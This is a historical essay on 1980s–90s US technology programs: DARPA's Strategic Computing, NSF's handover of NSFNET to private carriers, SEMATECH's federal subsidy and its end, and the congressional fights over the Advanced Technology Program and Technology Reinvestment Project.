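Schwartz favored the program's parallel computing work, run by Stephen Squires. Its best-known product was the Connection Machine, which had up to 65,536 simple processors and was made by Thinking Machines, a small Massachusetts company. DARPA also paid Intel to develop a series of parallel computers, one of which set a speed record in May 1991. These machines were good at scientific calculation, such as modeling air flowing over a wing, but AI programs were harder to divide among thousands of processors.

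Squires was executive secretary for a 1987 White House report that proposed a government-wide program in high-performance computing. The report borrowed much of Strategic Computing's method, including buying early machines for researchers to try. It left out AI, gave more weight to computer networks, and replaced the goal of intelligent machines with "grand challenges" such as forecasting the weather and designing drugs. President George H. W. Bush's advisers resisted at first because they disliked industrial policy, but his budget for fiscal 1992 included $638 million for the program. He signed the High Performance Computing Act in December 1991.

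Strategic Computing faded as the new program grew. DARPA published no annual report on it after 1988. In 1989 Squires wrote a plan for a second phase, but the agency never released it, and Fields did not mention the program in his budget testimony to Congress in March 1990. In the spring of 1993, GAO criticized DARPA for favoring Thinking Machines and Intel when it bought computers, and for neglecting software. Strategic Computing ended on June 30, and DARPA removed Squires from his post in August. Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy a year later.

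### Whether it failed or was absorbed

Roland and Shiman conclude that Strategic Computing "failed for want of connection". Its parts were supposed to build on one another, but mostly did not. The AI researchers could not make good use of the parallel computers, and nobody managed to combine the various expert-system techniques into one general tool. A later version of Carnegie Mellon's van used a commercial laptop that the program had not paid for.

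In *Computer technology*, a 2003 review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, John Alic argued that it was misleading to label the program a failure because it mixed research with development, and no single measure fits both. He also pointed out that military systems take 15 or 20 years to reach the field. But he reported that 90 percent of Thinking Machines' parallel computers went to federal agencies or defense contractors, which means the company had found few customers that were not spending public money.

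DARPA abandoned the program's goal but kept some of its parts. Speech recognition met its targets, and by 1989 one system could recognize a thousand words from any speaker with 94 percent accuracy. Parallel computing moved to a program with a larger budget, but no program took up the general-purpose intelligent machine. Gwern suggests in *ARPA and SCI* that many of the goals were premature, and later events support this. AI did eventually advance on massively parallel hardware, roughly as Kahn had hoped, but with neural networks and far more computing power than anyone could have bought in 1990. Schwartz was right about expert systems, and his small neural network program was closer to what eventually worked than most of what he cut.

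Strategic Computing ended quietly, without a vote in Congress, so nobody had to explain publicly what the billion dollars had bought. Roland and Shiman think Congress should require a review after any program of this size.

### A network for researchers

NSF built NSFNET so that scientists could share the five supercomputer centers it had funded in the mid-1980s, since most of those who needed the centers worked elsewhere. In 1986 the agency connected the centers and the National Center for Atmospheric Research with lines that carried 56 kilobits a second, about the speed of a later dial-up modem, and traffic soon overloaded the lines.

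In 1987 NSF asked for bids to build a faster network. It chose Merit Network, a consortium of Michigan universities that had teamed up with IBM, the telephone company MCI and the State of Michigan. The new network had three levels, according to Link Letter, Merit's newsletter. Each campus had its own network, the campuses in a region joined a regional network, and a national backbone carried traffic between regions. NSF paid for the backbone and helped support the regional networks.

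IBM took part because its large computers worked poorly with the Internet's protocols, which most universities used, and MCI because it wanted experience in carrying data as well as telephone calls. Merit Network's *NSFNET* (1995), the project's final report, records that both companies contributed much more money, staff and equipment than their agreements required.

The number of networks connected to the backbone grew from 217 in July 1988 to more than 50,000 in April 1995. Its traffic rose from 195 million packets (the small blocks into which the Internet divides data) in August 1988 to almost 24 billion in November 1994, doubling about every eleven months. The partners raised the speed of the lines first to 1.5 megabits a second and then, in the early 1990s, to 45. Several of the Internet's designers later put NSF's spending on the whole program at about $200 million from 1986 to 1995.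 In the backbone's last years, NSF spent about $11.5 million a year on it and another $7 million a year on grants to the regional networks. These amounts were small compared with spending on the other programs, and the universities paid for their own campus networks.

### How NSF handed it over

NSF began the handover of NSFNET without a finished plan. The process took about six years, and private companies carried a little more of the traffic after each step.

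The first step was NSF's acceptable use policy, which limited the backbone to traffic that supported research and education. A company's scientists could use it to exchange data with a university, but its sales staff could not use it to send price lists. The policy did not cover the regional networks' own lines, and NSF encouraged those networks to sign up business customers, whose fees would help pay for equipment that the universities also used. A business message from New York to California therefore needed a long-distance route that avoided the backbone, and companies started up to sell one. PSINet, whose founders borrowed on their credit cards, began offering service in January 1990, when UUNET was already in the business.

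In September 1990 Merit, IBM and MCI set up a nonprofit company, Advanced Network and Services (ANS), to run the backbone. Merit was still responsible to NSF for the service but now bought most of it from ANS. The government had been financing a separate network for researchers. Now it was buying space on a network owned by ANS, which could also sell space to others. In 1991 ANS created a for-profit subsidiary to sell access to businesses. Under its agreement with NSF, the subsidiary had to cover the cost of the business traffic and put any surplus into a fund for improving the regional networks.

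In 1991 PSINet, UUNET and CERFnet, a California regional network, founded the Commercial Internet eXchange to bypass the backbone. There they could exchange traffic without charging one another and without government rules on its content. ANS stayed out at first, then agreed in 1992 to connect on a trial basis.

NSF's founding law let it support computer networks for science and education, but by then the network it was paying for also carried business traffic, which made its legal position awkward. Congress settled the matter in October 1992 with a short amendment from Representative Rick Boucher of Virginia, whose subcommittee had held a hearing on NSFNET that March. The amendment let NSF support networks with substantial other uses, as long as those uses tended to make the networks better for research and education. It was part of a larger science education law and attracted little notice.

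In May 1993 NSF asked for bids on a new arrangement with no federal backbone for ordinary traffic. Private carriers would compete to provide long-distance service and exchange traffic at network access points, which telephone companies ran in or near New York, Washington, Chicago and San Francisco. Merit and a California research institute would keep track of the routes between networks. MCI would run a much faster network reserved for research that needed the speed.

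Last, NSF funded the regional networks, which had used the backbone free of charge and would now have to pay a private carrier. It gave them grants that would shrink to nothing over four years, and required the carriers the networks chose to connect to the main access points. Because the grants went to the networks, the carriers had to compete for the money. NSF also published the end date in advance, which gave the networks time to raise their fees or find more customers.

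The regional networks moved to private carriers one at a time, and on April 30, 1995, NSF shut the backbone down. Priscilla Huston, who managed the program, explained that the ordinary services the backbone had supplied "can now be acquired in the commercial sector." Federal support for networking continued, and by 1998 MCI's research network connected more than 100 universities.

### The complaint that it favored a few firms

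The 1990 arrangement angered ANS's competitors. NSF had approved it without opening it to other bidders, and for a while ANS was the only company that could sell businesses a direct route to the universities on the backbone. IBM and MCI had gained experience on a public project and could now profit from it. William Schrader, who ran PSINet, compared the arrangement to giving a federal park to Kmart. *The Cook Report on the Internet*, a newsletter, published similar criticisms for years.

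NSF's inspector general investigated and reported in 1993 that the office was "favorably impressed" with the program and had found no serious problems in its management. It still made 17 recommendations, some of them for the next round of bidding. Critics had some reason to discount this verdict because the inspector worked inside the agency under review. The later history of ANS is better evidence, since it did not come to dominate the market and sold its network to America Online for $35 million in 1995. The complaint was sound for 1990 to 1992, when NSF let one supplier sell to businesses on the network that the government was paying to use. The 1993 bidding corrected much of this by dividing the work among several companies.

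A second, longer-lasting criticism is that NSF let the carriers set their own terms for connecting to one another. No rule required a large network to accept traffic from a small one or limited what it could charge. The public access points soon became congested, and the largest carriers began to exchange most of their traffic through private links. In 1997 UUNET told smaller providers that it would no longer exchange traffic with them for free.

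NSF's defenders could answer that it was a research agency with no power to regulate telephone companies, and that new companies could easily enter the business. Competition law also dealt with the most serious case. When WorldCom, which owned UUNET, agreed to buy MCI, American and European authorities made MCI sell its Internet business first, and Cable & Wireless bought it in 1998 for $1.75 billion. The sale protected against a single dominant carrier but gave small providers no right to connect. NSF could have made that right a condition of its grants to the regional networks, since it was already telling their carriers where to connect.

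### Sponsors and customers

Stephen Wolff was NSF's head of networking from NSFNET's first year almost to its end. DARPA's computing office had five directors between 1985 and 1991, including one acting director, and most of them had a new idea of what Strategic Computing was for. Because the program had no law of its own, its purpose depended on the director, and a skeptical one could end most of its AI work by moving money among projects.

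The two programs' users differed even more. By 1995 universities depended on NSFNET, but they did not need NSF to run it, because they were already paying for part of their connections and several companies wanted to sell them the rest. Strategic Computing was developing technology for customers who had not asked for it. User interest mattered within Strategic Computing too. The Navy worked closely with the researchers on its planning software and took it over when DARPA's funding ended. The Army had shown much less interest in the driverless vehicle, which no one took over.

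Barry Leiner, who managed DARPA's network research in 1983, kept his projects out of Strategic Computing because he thought they would do better without the publicity and the politics. The computer scientist Jonathan Bowen, reviewing the history in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, wondered what might have happened if the program had supported networks instead of AI. The networks would have had more money for a few years and then shared in the cuts of 1986. By the time DARPA added networking to its plans at the end of the decade, NSF had taken the lead.

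## SEMATECH and the end of its federal money in 1996

SEMATECH, short for semiconductor manufacturing technology, was a research consortium that 14 American chip makers formed in 1987 to catch up with their Japanese competitors. The federal government matched the companies' contributions until 1996, at about $100 million a year for most of that time. SEMATECH chose the end date itself, announcing in 1994 that it would stop asking for federal money, and after 1996 its members paid for the work on their own. NSF, by contrast, drew up the schedule on which private carriers took over NSFNET's traffic in 1995.

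### Why the chip makers wanted help

In the mid-1970s American companies had about two-thirds of the world market for chips and almost all of the market for chipmaking machines. By 1985 they had lost the lead, according to the recollections of William Spencer, a later head of SEMATECH, in the National Academies' *A Lesson About Precompetitive Collaboration*. Japanese companies had taken over memory chips, the largest part of the market. They had sold some below cost, which a 1986 trade agreement was supposed to stop, but they also ran better factories.

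Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, compared American and Japanese chip plants at a symposium recorded in the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience*. American plants got 80 to 90 percent of their wafers, the silicon discs on which many chips are made at once, to the end of the production line, while Japanese plants got 98 percent. With the same equipment, a Japanese plant turned out two to three times as many wafers in the same time.

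The American chip companies had wanted the government to be only a customer. Charles Sporck of National Semiconductor persuaded them to consider working together, and after much debate their trade association asked Washington for help. It argued that both the economy and the military needed a domestic chip industry, and a Defense Department advisory board had warned in 1987 of the military danger of losing it. That December Congress authorized the department to make grants to SEMATECH, and in 1988 the department put DARPA in charge of the grants.

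Government money, including any from the state of Texas, could cover no more than half the cost of SEMATECH's research. Each member paid annual dues of 1 percent of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million, and had to give two years' notice before leaving. The consortium accepted only American companies and turned away Japan's NEC in 1988. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that the Pentagon expected to pay for five years and that the companies would take over the whole cost when the federal money ran out. SEMATECH's supporters therefore promised from the start that federal funding would end, but they set no schedule for reducing it.

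### A factory without customers

California offered $125 million in incentives to attract SEMATECH, but the consortium chose Austin, Texas. It spent $177 million there, mostly in 1988 and 1989, to build a chip factory with its own utility building and to renovate an office building. Its planners wanted two production lines, one using memory technology from IBM and the other from AT&T, where engineers would perfect new manufacturing methods to take back to their companies.

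SEMATECH's approach did not work. Moore recalled that engineers could do little to improve manufacturing without running a factory at full volume, and SEMATECH could not do that because its charter from Congress did not allow it to make chips for sale. The members also disagreed about what they were paying for, with some expecting the next generation of technology and others expecting joint research on factory methods. They spent far more on their own process research than SEMATECH did, and they were reluctant to lend it their best engineers. One engineer told Spencer that her company had instructed her to "listen, don't talk, and lock your file cabinet."

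SEMATECH had trouble finding someone to run it. Robert Noyce, an inventor of the integrated circuit, took the job almost by default and held it until he died in 1990. William Spencer, a former Xerox executive, succeeded him that October.

In 1989 SEMATECH reduced its production plans but could not cancel all its equipment orders. It paid $2.02 million for one machine that implants ions in silicon, then leased it to a company for $315,000. By the end of 1991 it owned surplus equipment that had cost $55.2 million.

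### The turn to suppliers

While the consortium struggled with its factory, the American companies that made chip-making machines were in worse trouble than the chip makers. The nine largest makers of these machines were all American in 1980, but by 1990 four of the top five were Japanese. Many American suppliers were small and short of cash. SEMATECH's members feared having to buy machines from firms with ties to their Japanese rivals, and they reported that some Japanese suppliers had delivered advanced machines to them at least two years late.

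SEMATECH therefore shifted its money to the suppliers. *SEMATECH 1990* (Mayer 1990), a federal advisory council's report to Congress, shows that outside research projects rose from 20 percent of SEMATECH's budget in 1988 to a planned 53 percent in 1990. About half of the outside money in 1990 was for lithography, the step in which a machine called a stepper projects circuit patterns onto a wafer. Japanese companies controlled more than 80 percent of that market by 1991. SEMATECH bought 14 steppers from GCA, an American company, and placed them in four members' factories, where engineers could test them in real production and tell GCA what to fix.

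The new approach was more useful to large companies, which already had good manufacturing processes and wanted American suppliers to survive. Smaller members had joined to get processes they could not develop themselves. LSI Logic and Harris told GAO that they had not received the returns they expected, and both left in the early 1990s, as did Micron.

Outsiders complained too. T. J. Rodgers, who ran Cypress Semiconductor, told the Los Angeles Times (*Chip-Making Partnership Suffering Growing Pains*) that SEMATECH was giving "kick-back contracts" to suppliers that worked with its own members. SEMATECH answered that only 4 to 5 percent of its $160 million in equipment contracts went back to members. Robert Graham of Novellus, a respected supplier with no contract, objected that SEMATECH picked one company for each technology, usually the biggest. Outsiders could not check either complaint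 because SEMATECH kept its spending secret on national security grounds.

### Beyond the first five years

The original federal commitment ended with fiscal 1992. DARPA told GAO, Congress's auditor, that it would then phase out money reserved for SEMATECH. According to GAO's *SEMATECH's Technological Progress and Proposed R&D Program* (1992), DARPA planned to spend $80 million a year on chip manufacturing research through fiscal 1997. SEMATECH would receive all of it in the first year, but would then have to compete for it with universities and individual companies. DARPA considered the consortium a great success and thought the industry should now be mainly responsible for supporting it.

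GAO asked the members whether they would pay more to make up for a federal cut from $100 million to $80 million. Ten of the 12 remaining members refused or indicated that they would refuse. Texas Instruments and AT&T said any extra money would have to come out of their own research. SEMATECH said it could not meet its goals on less than $200 million a year.

The companies had good reason to refuse while Congress was still deciding, so these answers were also arguments in a budget dispute. Congress did not follow DARPA's plan. GAO's *Financial Audit* (1995) shows that the consortium received about $100 million a year through fiscal 1993 and about $90 million in each of the next two years.

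### Who ended the funding

People have given three explanations for why the money stopped. Gordon Moore said that the industry decided it "was not appropriate" to ask for more, which surprised people in Washington, "where programs seem to have a life of their own." Press reports from 1992, such as Tech Monitor's, blamed DARPA's decision to spread its money more widely. *How Corporate Welfare Won*, a 1996 study by Stephen Moore and Dean Stansel for the libertarian Cato Institute, listed SEMATECH among the subsidies that the new Republican majority in Congress had eliminated or "substantially" eliminated.

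| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 1988 | The companies are expected to pay the whole cost once federal money runs out |
| Mid-1992 | DARPA plans to reserve money for SEMATECH only through fiscal 1993 |
| July 15, 1994 | SEMATECH announces that it will not seek federal money after December 31, 1996 |
| November 1994 | Republicans win control of both houses of Congress |
| February 1995 | President Clinton requests $89.6 million for SEMATECH for fiscal 1996, the same as the year before |
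| Late 1995 | Congress provides $39.0 million |
| December 31, 1996 | End date announced in 1994 |

The dates support Gordon Moore's account. SEMATECH made its announcement almost four months before the election that gave Republicans control of Congress. Congress did cut the final year's payment, by 56 percent according to Cato's own figures, but did not eliminate it. In May 1996 Cato's authors were still urging Congress to end the program at once. *193-nanometer lithography next challenge for Sematech* (Rhea 1997), a trade magazine article, dates the end of congressional support to about 1994, but SEMATECH received about $90 million for fiscal 1995.

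DARPA's plan does not fully explain why the federal money ended, because Congress overrode it for at least two years. The plan was still a warning to the companies that their special status would not last. Congress also expected the funding to end. It created a new advisory council on chip technology in a 1993 law, and the Department of Defense's *Charter Semiconductor Technology Council* limits the council's work to the period in which SEMATECH received federal funding. Washington had no reason to be surprised by the companies' 1988 promise, though it may have been surprised that they kept it.

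It is harder to say why the companies acted in July 1994. *SEMATECH CEO assesses U.S. semiconductor industry* (Kahn, 1994) reports a lecture that February in which Spencer warned that the industry's biggest risk was to say its problems were solved. By 1997 he was saying that SEMATECH had achieved its original purpose. Because the industry had recovered, the subsidy was hard to defend and the companies could easily give it up. Several members had also given notice that they intended to resign, so the consortium could not count on its private money either. GAO criticized SEMATECH for leaving both the announcement and the effect of the resignations out of its 1994 financial statements.

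The companies made the decision to give up federal money, but their announcement did not bind anyone. The election made the decision difficult to reverse, because SEMATECH would have had to ask for money from a Congress that was cutting similar programs, including the Advanced Technology Program.

By GAO's figures and Cato's, the federal government had provided about $820 million by the end. Moore's total was about $850 million.

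### How much of the recovery was SEMATECH's

American chip makers' share of the world market rose from 34.9 percent in 1990 to 36.5 percent in 1991, according to the research firm Dataquest. Spencer put the American share at 43 percent in 1997, ahead of Japan's 37 percent. American factories also improved. The table shows the share of chips on a finished wafer that worked when tested, as VLSI Research reported it to GAO.

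| Year | United States | Japan | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 60% | 75% | 15 |
| 1987 | 60% | 79% | 19 |
| 1988 | 67% | 81% | 14 |
| 1989 | 74% | 85% | 11 |
| 1990 | 80% | 89% | 9 |
| 1991 | 84% | 93% | 9 |

The timing casts doubt on VLSI Research's claim that SEMATECH helped narrow the gap. Most of the improvement came between 1987 and 1989, but SEMATECH had only three supplier contracts by mid-1989, and GAO found in 1992 that the advanced equipment from its projects was only beginning to reach chip makers. The consortium may have helped earlier by letting companies compare their methods, which they had avoided for fear of antitrust law until Congress gave them protection. Moore thought this exchange was one of its main contributions, though hard to measure.

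There is stronger evidence that members bought more American equipment. Early in 1989, members expected to buy less than 40 percent of the machines for their advanced factories from American suppliers. By 1992, Motorola was equipping a new factory with almost 80 percent American machines, and Intel planned to give American suppliers $150 million in orders that would otherwise have gone abroad. VLSI Research also found that customers complained much less about breakdowns.

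SEMATECH failed in lithography, the field where it spent the most. It spent $145 million there between 1988 and 1992, mainly on work with GCA and Silicon Valley Group. Both companies produced competitive machines, but chip makers bought few of GCA's, even after SEMATECH had helped to improve them. GCA's owner closed it in 1993, and the Dutch company ASML bought Silicon Valley Group in 2001.

The recovery in market share had several other causes. Spencer listed tariffs, exchange rates, trade barriers and changes in technology. The yen had risen, which made Japanese chips more expensive to produce in dollar terms. David Mowery, an economist at Berkeley, pointed out that American companies had moved into new products instead of competing in the memory market. By 1997 they had 85 percent of the world market for microprocessors, the chips that run personal computers. He also noted that Japan's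 economy was in a long slump and that new chip makers elsewhere were buying American equipment.

Moore defended the public investment by noting that Intel was paying more in taxes each quarter than the government had spent on SEMATECH in total. This is a weak argument, because Intel's profits came mostly from microprocessors it had designed itself and would have sold without SEMATECH.

### What happened to members' research spending

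In 1996, the economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow tried a more careful test of whether joining SEMATECH changed how much a company spent on research and development (R&D). Companies underinvest in research when rivals can copy the results. A consortium might solve this problem by having everyone commit money together, which should raise members' spending. It might also lower their spending by saving them from each paying for the same work. Irwin and Klenow thought only the first effect could justify a subsidy, since companies would gladly save money without one.

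They used 71 companies' records from 1971 to 1993 and estimated an equation of this form:

R&D as a share of sales = company constant + year constant + *a* × last year's share + *b* × SEMATECH membership

The estimate of how SEMATECH membership affected research spending adjusts for each company's age, for lasting differences in spending between companies, and for booms and slumps that affect them all. With larger companies given more weight, members spent an estimated 1.53 percentage points of sales less on research than they otherwise would have, a total reduction of roughly $300 million a year. The effect builds up because each year's spending depends partly on the previous year's. With a coefficient of 0.36 on the previous year's spending, the long-run reduction is 1.53 ÷ (1 − 0.36), or 2.4 percentage points of sales.

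Flamm and Wang (2003), in *SEMATECH Revisited*, reran Irwin and Klenow's analysis and found that the two had printed the results for research as a share of sales under the heading for research as a share of assets. In the version that weighted all companies equally, the published figure of −1.04 should have been about −0.01, or essentially no effect. The sample was also poorly suited to the purpose, because only six of the 71 companies were SEMATECH members and 12 did not make or design chips.

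Kenneth Flamm and Qifei Wang also rejected the reasoning about subsidies. Companies that jointly commit to research can spend less in total if little of it leaks to rivals, so a fall in spending does not prove that SEMATECH only removed duplication. Sharing can also raise spending. Suppose two companies would each have to spend $60 million on preliminary research and $20 million on a product that would bring in $70 million. Each would lose $10 million, so neither starts. If they split the preliminary research, each spends $50 million and makes a $20 million profit, and total research spending rises from nothing to $100 million.

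Their own estimates covered 46 more companies and ran to 1998. When they weighted companies by size and included only those that make or design integrated circuits, members' research spending was about 4 percentage points lower as a share of sales in the long run. A second method, which corrects a known bias in equations that include last year's value, gave no estimate reliably different from zero. Flamm had earlier told the symposium at which Moore spoke that the effect was roughly zero. The two authors concluded that SEMATECH had probably reduced members' spending somewhat.

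The companies could have spent less without doing less useful research. If ten companies share one $10 million experiment instead of each paying for their own, their combined spending falls by $90 million and they learn just as much. These estimates therefore cannot show whether the public money was well spent, even if the companies' accounts were perfect.

### Why members kept paying

SEMATECH's members showed how much they valued it by raising their own contributions by about half after its federal money ended in 1996. Its 1997 budget was about $150 million, all from its 10 members, which was a quarter less than before.

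In 1993, SEMATECH's 11 members contributed $100 million, and federal matching funds brought the research budget to $200 million. Each member paid about $9 million on average for access to all of the results, or less than 5 cents per dollar of research. In 1997, without the federal money, each paid about $15 million for access to $150 million of research, or 10 cents per dollar. Companies that had joined only for the federal match would have left when the price doubled, but membership fell only from 11 to 10.

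The members had found several reasons to stay. By 1992 six of them told GAO they were at least breaking even, and two more had first broken even in 1991. NCR said it had adopted new technology 9 to 12 months sooner. A shared program could also set standards for suppliers that no single chip maker could impose. SEMATECH's formula for the full cost of owning a machine, including the cost of the wafers it spoils, became common in the industry. Membership cost little compared with what the companies spent on their own research and factories, and the government had already paid for half of the Austin site.

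The members' payments show only what the consortium was worth to them. Governments subsidize research mainly for its benefits to others, who in SEMATECH's case included suppliers and chip makers that never joined. If the members had quit, the work could have been useless, or most of its benefits could have gone to outsiders. Since they stayed, they might have been willing to pay the full cost years earlier. Mowery asked whether a shorter grant or a loan would have done as well.

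The government's money was probably necessary at the start. Clark McFadden, a lawyer who chaired the panel at the symposium, thought SEMATECH probably would not have formed without it, because federal participation made most companies feel they had to join. There is a weaker case that the money was still needed in later years. Intel and most of the industry lost money in 1986, and some members had only just begun to see a return in 1992. By 1996 the world market for chips was about $150 billion a year and growing quickly. The companies were willing to pay then, but that does not prove they would have paid in 1992, when most refused to cover a $20 million cut.

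### From national project to international consortium

Chip makers wanted to move from wafers 200 millimeters across to 300-millimeter ones, which hold more than twice as many chips. They had to move together because the equipment makers could not afford to develop machines for both sizes. In 1995 SEMATECH decided to work with foreign companies on the change. In 1998 it set up International SEMATECH, and the next year the original consortium merged into it. The new body soon had 13 members, eight American and five foreign, including Taiwan's TSMC. The organizers invited no Japanese companies, according to Semiconductor Digest, although they expected to cooperate with Japan's chip consortium.

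Congress had paid for SEMATECH to strengthen American companies against foreign ones, and it would have been hard to defend spending that money on a consortium with foreign members. Without federal funds, the companies could choose partners by what they contributed. The new foreign members also helped replace the American companies that left. Moore was disappointed that almost no new American company had ever joined.

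SEMATECH later took government money again, this time from New York State, which wanted to build a chip industry around Albany. The consortium opened a research center there in the early 2000s and then moved its headquarters from Austin. Its largest members gradually found that they could do more of the research alone or with their suppliers. Intel and Samsung left around 2015, and SUNY Polytechnic Institute, a state college in Albany, absorbed the rest. By then, SEMATECH had operated without federal money for several times as long as it had planned to receive it.

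## The Advanced Technology Program and the Technology Reinvestment Project

SEMATECH's members gave up their subsidy because they had decided they could do without it. In the same budget year, fiscal 1996, the new Republican majority in Congress tried to take subsidies away from companies that still wanted them. Two of its main targets were the Commerce Department's Advanced Technology Program (ATP), which shared the cost of risky company research, and the Defense Department's Technology Reinvestment Project (TRP), which did the same for products with both military and civilian uses.

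In May 1996 Moore and Stansel listed the Advanced Technology Program (ATP) and the Technology Reinvestment Project (TRP) among the programs that Congress had wholly or largely eliminated. The TRP ended that September, but the ATP received money for another eleven years, and Congress then funded a replacement until 2011.

### How companies won awards

Congress created the ATP in a 1988 trade law because members worried that American companies were slow to turn discoveries into products. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department laboratory, ran it. The program funded technology that was past basic science but not yet ready to sell. Government and academic scientists judged each proposal's technology, and people from industry judged its business plan.

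Schacht (2008), in *The Advanced Technology Program*, describes the program's funding terms. A single company could receive up to $2 million over three years. A large company had to pay at least 60 percent of the total cost, so it needed a project of at least $5 million to collect the full amount. Small and medium-sized companies had to cover only their overhead. Joint ventures could receive any amount for up to five years if the private partners paid more than half of the cost.

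Congress approved the TRP near the end of George H. W. Bush's presidency, but his administration resisted starting it, and Clinton launched it in early 1993. DARPA managed the project, and a council drawn from several agencies ran the competitions. Applicants had to form teams led by industry, pay at least half the cost, and show that the technology could support itself commercially within five years. One team worked on infrared sensors that did not need cooling. The Army's existing sensors were too expensive to give to ordinary soldiers, and sales to fire departments and factories might bring the price down.

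By August 1993, companies had sent in more than 2,800 proposals asking for $9.0 billion, according to the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993). That was 19 times the $472 million on offer.

### Expansion under Clinton

The ATP's budget grew from $10 million in fiscal 1990 to $67.9 million in fiscal 1993. Congress then gave it $199.5 million for 1994 and about $431 million for 1995. Cohen and Noll (1995), in *Privatizing Public Research*, reported that Clinton wanted $750 million a year for the ATP by fiscal 1997. They also put the TRP's budget at $472 million for 1993 and $575 million for 1994. The TRP had $443 million for 1995, and Clinton asked for $500 million for 1996.

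Clinton promised more than the TRP could deliver. In April 1993 he nicknamed the project "Operation Restore Jobs". Its managers had never thought of it as a jobs program, and research grants were a slow way to replace the defense factory jobs lost after the Cold War.

Cohen and Noll doubted that support for either program would last. They expected some projects to fail and successful ones to make enemies of the companies that lost business as a result.

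### The attack on business subsidies

Republicans took control of Congress in January 1995 and tried to take back money that Congress had already provided. In February the House Appropriations Committee voted along party lines to cancel $425 million of the TRP's 1995 funding and $77 million left over from 1994, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Panel Axes Defense Conversion*. The full House then passed a bill that cut $500 million from the TRP and $107 million from the ATP.

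The final law, which Clinton signed on April 10, was milder toward the ATP. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 104-6* (1995) rescinded $90 million of the program's money. It took $513 million from the Pentagon's research account for defense-wide agencies, without specifying how much should come from the TRP. It also barred new TRP awards until the Pentagon certified that military staff made up a majority of every review panel.

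The House's far more ambitious budget plan that June listed $74.5 billion in cuts to business subsidies over seven years and called for closing the Departments of Commerce, Energy and Education. Moore and Stansel found that by the following spring, Congress had cut spending on 35 programs they considered the least defensible from $19.5 billion to $16.6 billion, leaving about 85 percent in place. All three departments survived. Republicans themselves had protected some of the subsidies. California's members, for example, helped save a program that paid for advertising wine and other farm products abroad.

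Cato chose the 35 programs itself, and some are odd examples of business subsidies. The list includes the Army Corps of Engineers and the agency that runs the National Weather Service, both of which are large and lost little. Leaving them out lowers the surviving share only to 82 percent, so the finding does not depend on them.

Cato's figures also show that the ATP had not been "eliminated", since it still had $221 million for 1996. Moore and Stansel called this a 49 percent cut, measuring from the original 1995 appropriation, before the April rescission. Measured from what the program had left after the rescission, the cut was 35 percent.

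### The veto of December 1995

In the fall of 1995 Congress passed a spending bill for the Commerce, Justice and State Departments that gave the ATP no new money and barred new competitions. Clinton vetoed it on December 19. In his *Message to the House of Representatives Returning Without Approval* (1995), he wrote that it made "no sense to eliminate" the ATP, which he described as industry-driven and highly competitive. He had several other objections, including the loss of his program to put 100,000 more police officers on the street.

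The veto did not fund the ATP, but Congress still had to pass a spending law for the three departments. After a series of stopgap measures, a combined bill signed on April 26, 1996, gave the ATP its $221 million. Opponents tried to restrict the money to existing awards, but NIST had announced a new competition by June, according to *Recent Developments* (1996) in FYI, the American Institute of Physics' science policy newsletter.

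The program's small size helped it survive. It cost less than 0.02 percent of federal spending, so Republicans could easily give way on it in a negotiation over much larger sums. The next year the House committee recommended $110.5 million to close the program and the Senate committee recommended $60 million. After the year-end talks with the White House, the ATP received $225 million.

Clinton did not do the same for the TRP. He let the defense spending bill for 1996 become law without his signature, although it provided much less for dual-use projects than he had requested. Moore and Stansel put the TRP's share at $195 million.

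### Why the Pentagon project had so few friends

The military had little reason to defend the TRP. The services had no seats on the council that ran the 1993 and 1994 competitions and did not choose the technologies. Even the Democratic Congress had objected to this in September 1994. In *Technology Reinvestment Project* (1995), David Cooper of GAO examined 11 randomly chosen projects for the Senate and found that six were clearly aimed at military needs and five had only an indirect connection to them. One of the five was meant to keep military explosives specialists employed by having them design tools to free people from wrecked cars. The company later decided to build one of the tools without explosives.

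The project also lost the support of unions and peace groups once they saw that it would not quickly replace defense jobs, according to *The Dual-Use Dilemma* in Issues in Science and Technology. Established defense contractors did not welcome the commercial competitors that the team rule brought in. Awards averaged about $5.8 million, and many companies preferred the tax breaks that Republicans were offering, which were larger and easier to get.

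The managers had also kept politics out of the selection, and they lost allies in Congress as a result. Cohen and Noll report that members reserved more than a quarter of the 1994 money for a list of favored projects, many of them in California. The head of the program persuaded Congress to withdraw the list by paying for the projects from other funds. California firms still won about a fifth of the money, but the 1995 vote split along party lines anyway.

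When the TRP closed at the end of fiscal 1996, the Pentagon replaced it with smaller programs run by the individual military services. According to Laser Focus World's *Dual-use technology is still big business*, companies paid half the cost, a central Pentagon office paid a quarter and the service paid the last quarter, so a project now needed a service willing to spend its own money on it.

A later Pentagon review of 112 TRP projects found that 33 percent had moved into military use, compared with an estimated 18 percent for traditional defense research, according to SSTI, a nonprofit that follows technology programs. DARPA had managed the projects and paid for the review, so the comparison needs some caution. If it is roughly right, the TRP served the military better than its critics in Congress believed.

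### Eleven more years

The table shows, in millions of dollars, what the president requested for the ATP, what the House or its appropriations committee proposed, and what the program received. Figures from 2008 on are for the ATP's replacement, the Technology Innovation Program, except the House's 2008 figure, which is for the ATP. A dash marks a figure missing from the sources.

| Fiscal year | President's request | House figure | Final amount |
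|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 451.0 | – | 340.5 |
| 1996 | 490.9 | 0 | 221.0 |
| 1997 | 345.0 | 110.5 | 225.0 |
| 1998 | 275.6 | 185.0 | 192.5 |
| 1999 | 259.9 | – | 197.5 |
| 2000 | 238.7 | 0 | 142.6 |
| 2001 | 175.5 | 0 | 145.7 |
| 2002 | no new awards | 0 | 184.5 |
| 2003 | – | – | 178.8 |
| 2004 | 0 | 0 | 170.5 |
| 2005 | 0 | 0 | 136.5 |
| 2006 | 0 | 0 | 79.0 |
| 2007 | 0 | 0 | 79.0 |
| 2008 | 0 | 93.1 | 65.2 |
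| 2009 | 0 | – | 65.0 |
| 2010 | 69.9 | 69.9 | 69.9 |
| 2011 | 79.9 | 44.9 | 44.8 |
| 2012 | 75.0 | 0 | 0 |

Some House Republicans opposed ending the ATP. In September 1997 the House rejected an amendment to close it by 235 votes to 177. About 79 percent of Republicans and 5 percent of Democrats voted for the amendment, according to *Effort to Terminate Advanced Technology Program Fails* (AIP's FYI, 1997). Three years later, no member rose to object when the House approved a bill with no money for the ATP. By then members on both sides expected the final negotiations to restore the funding.

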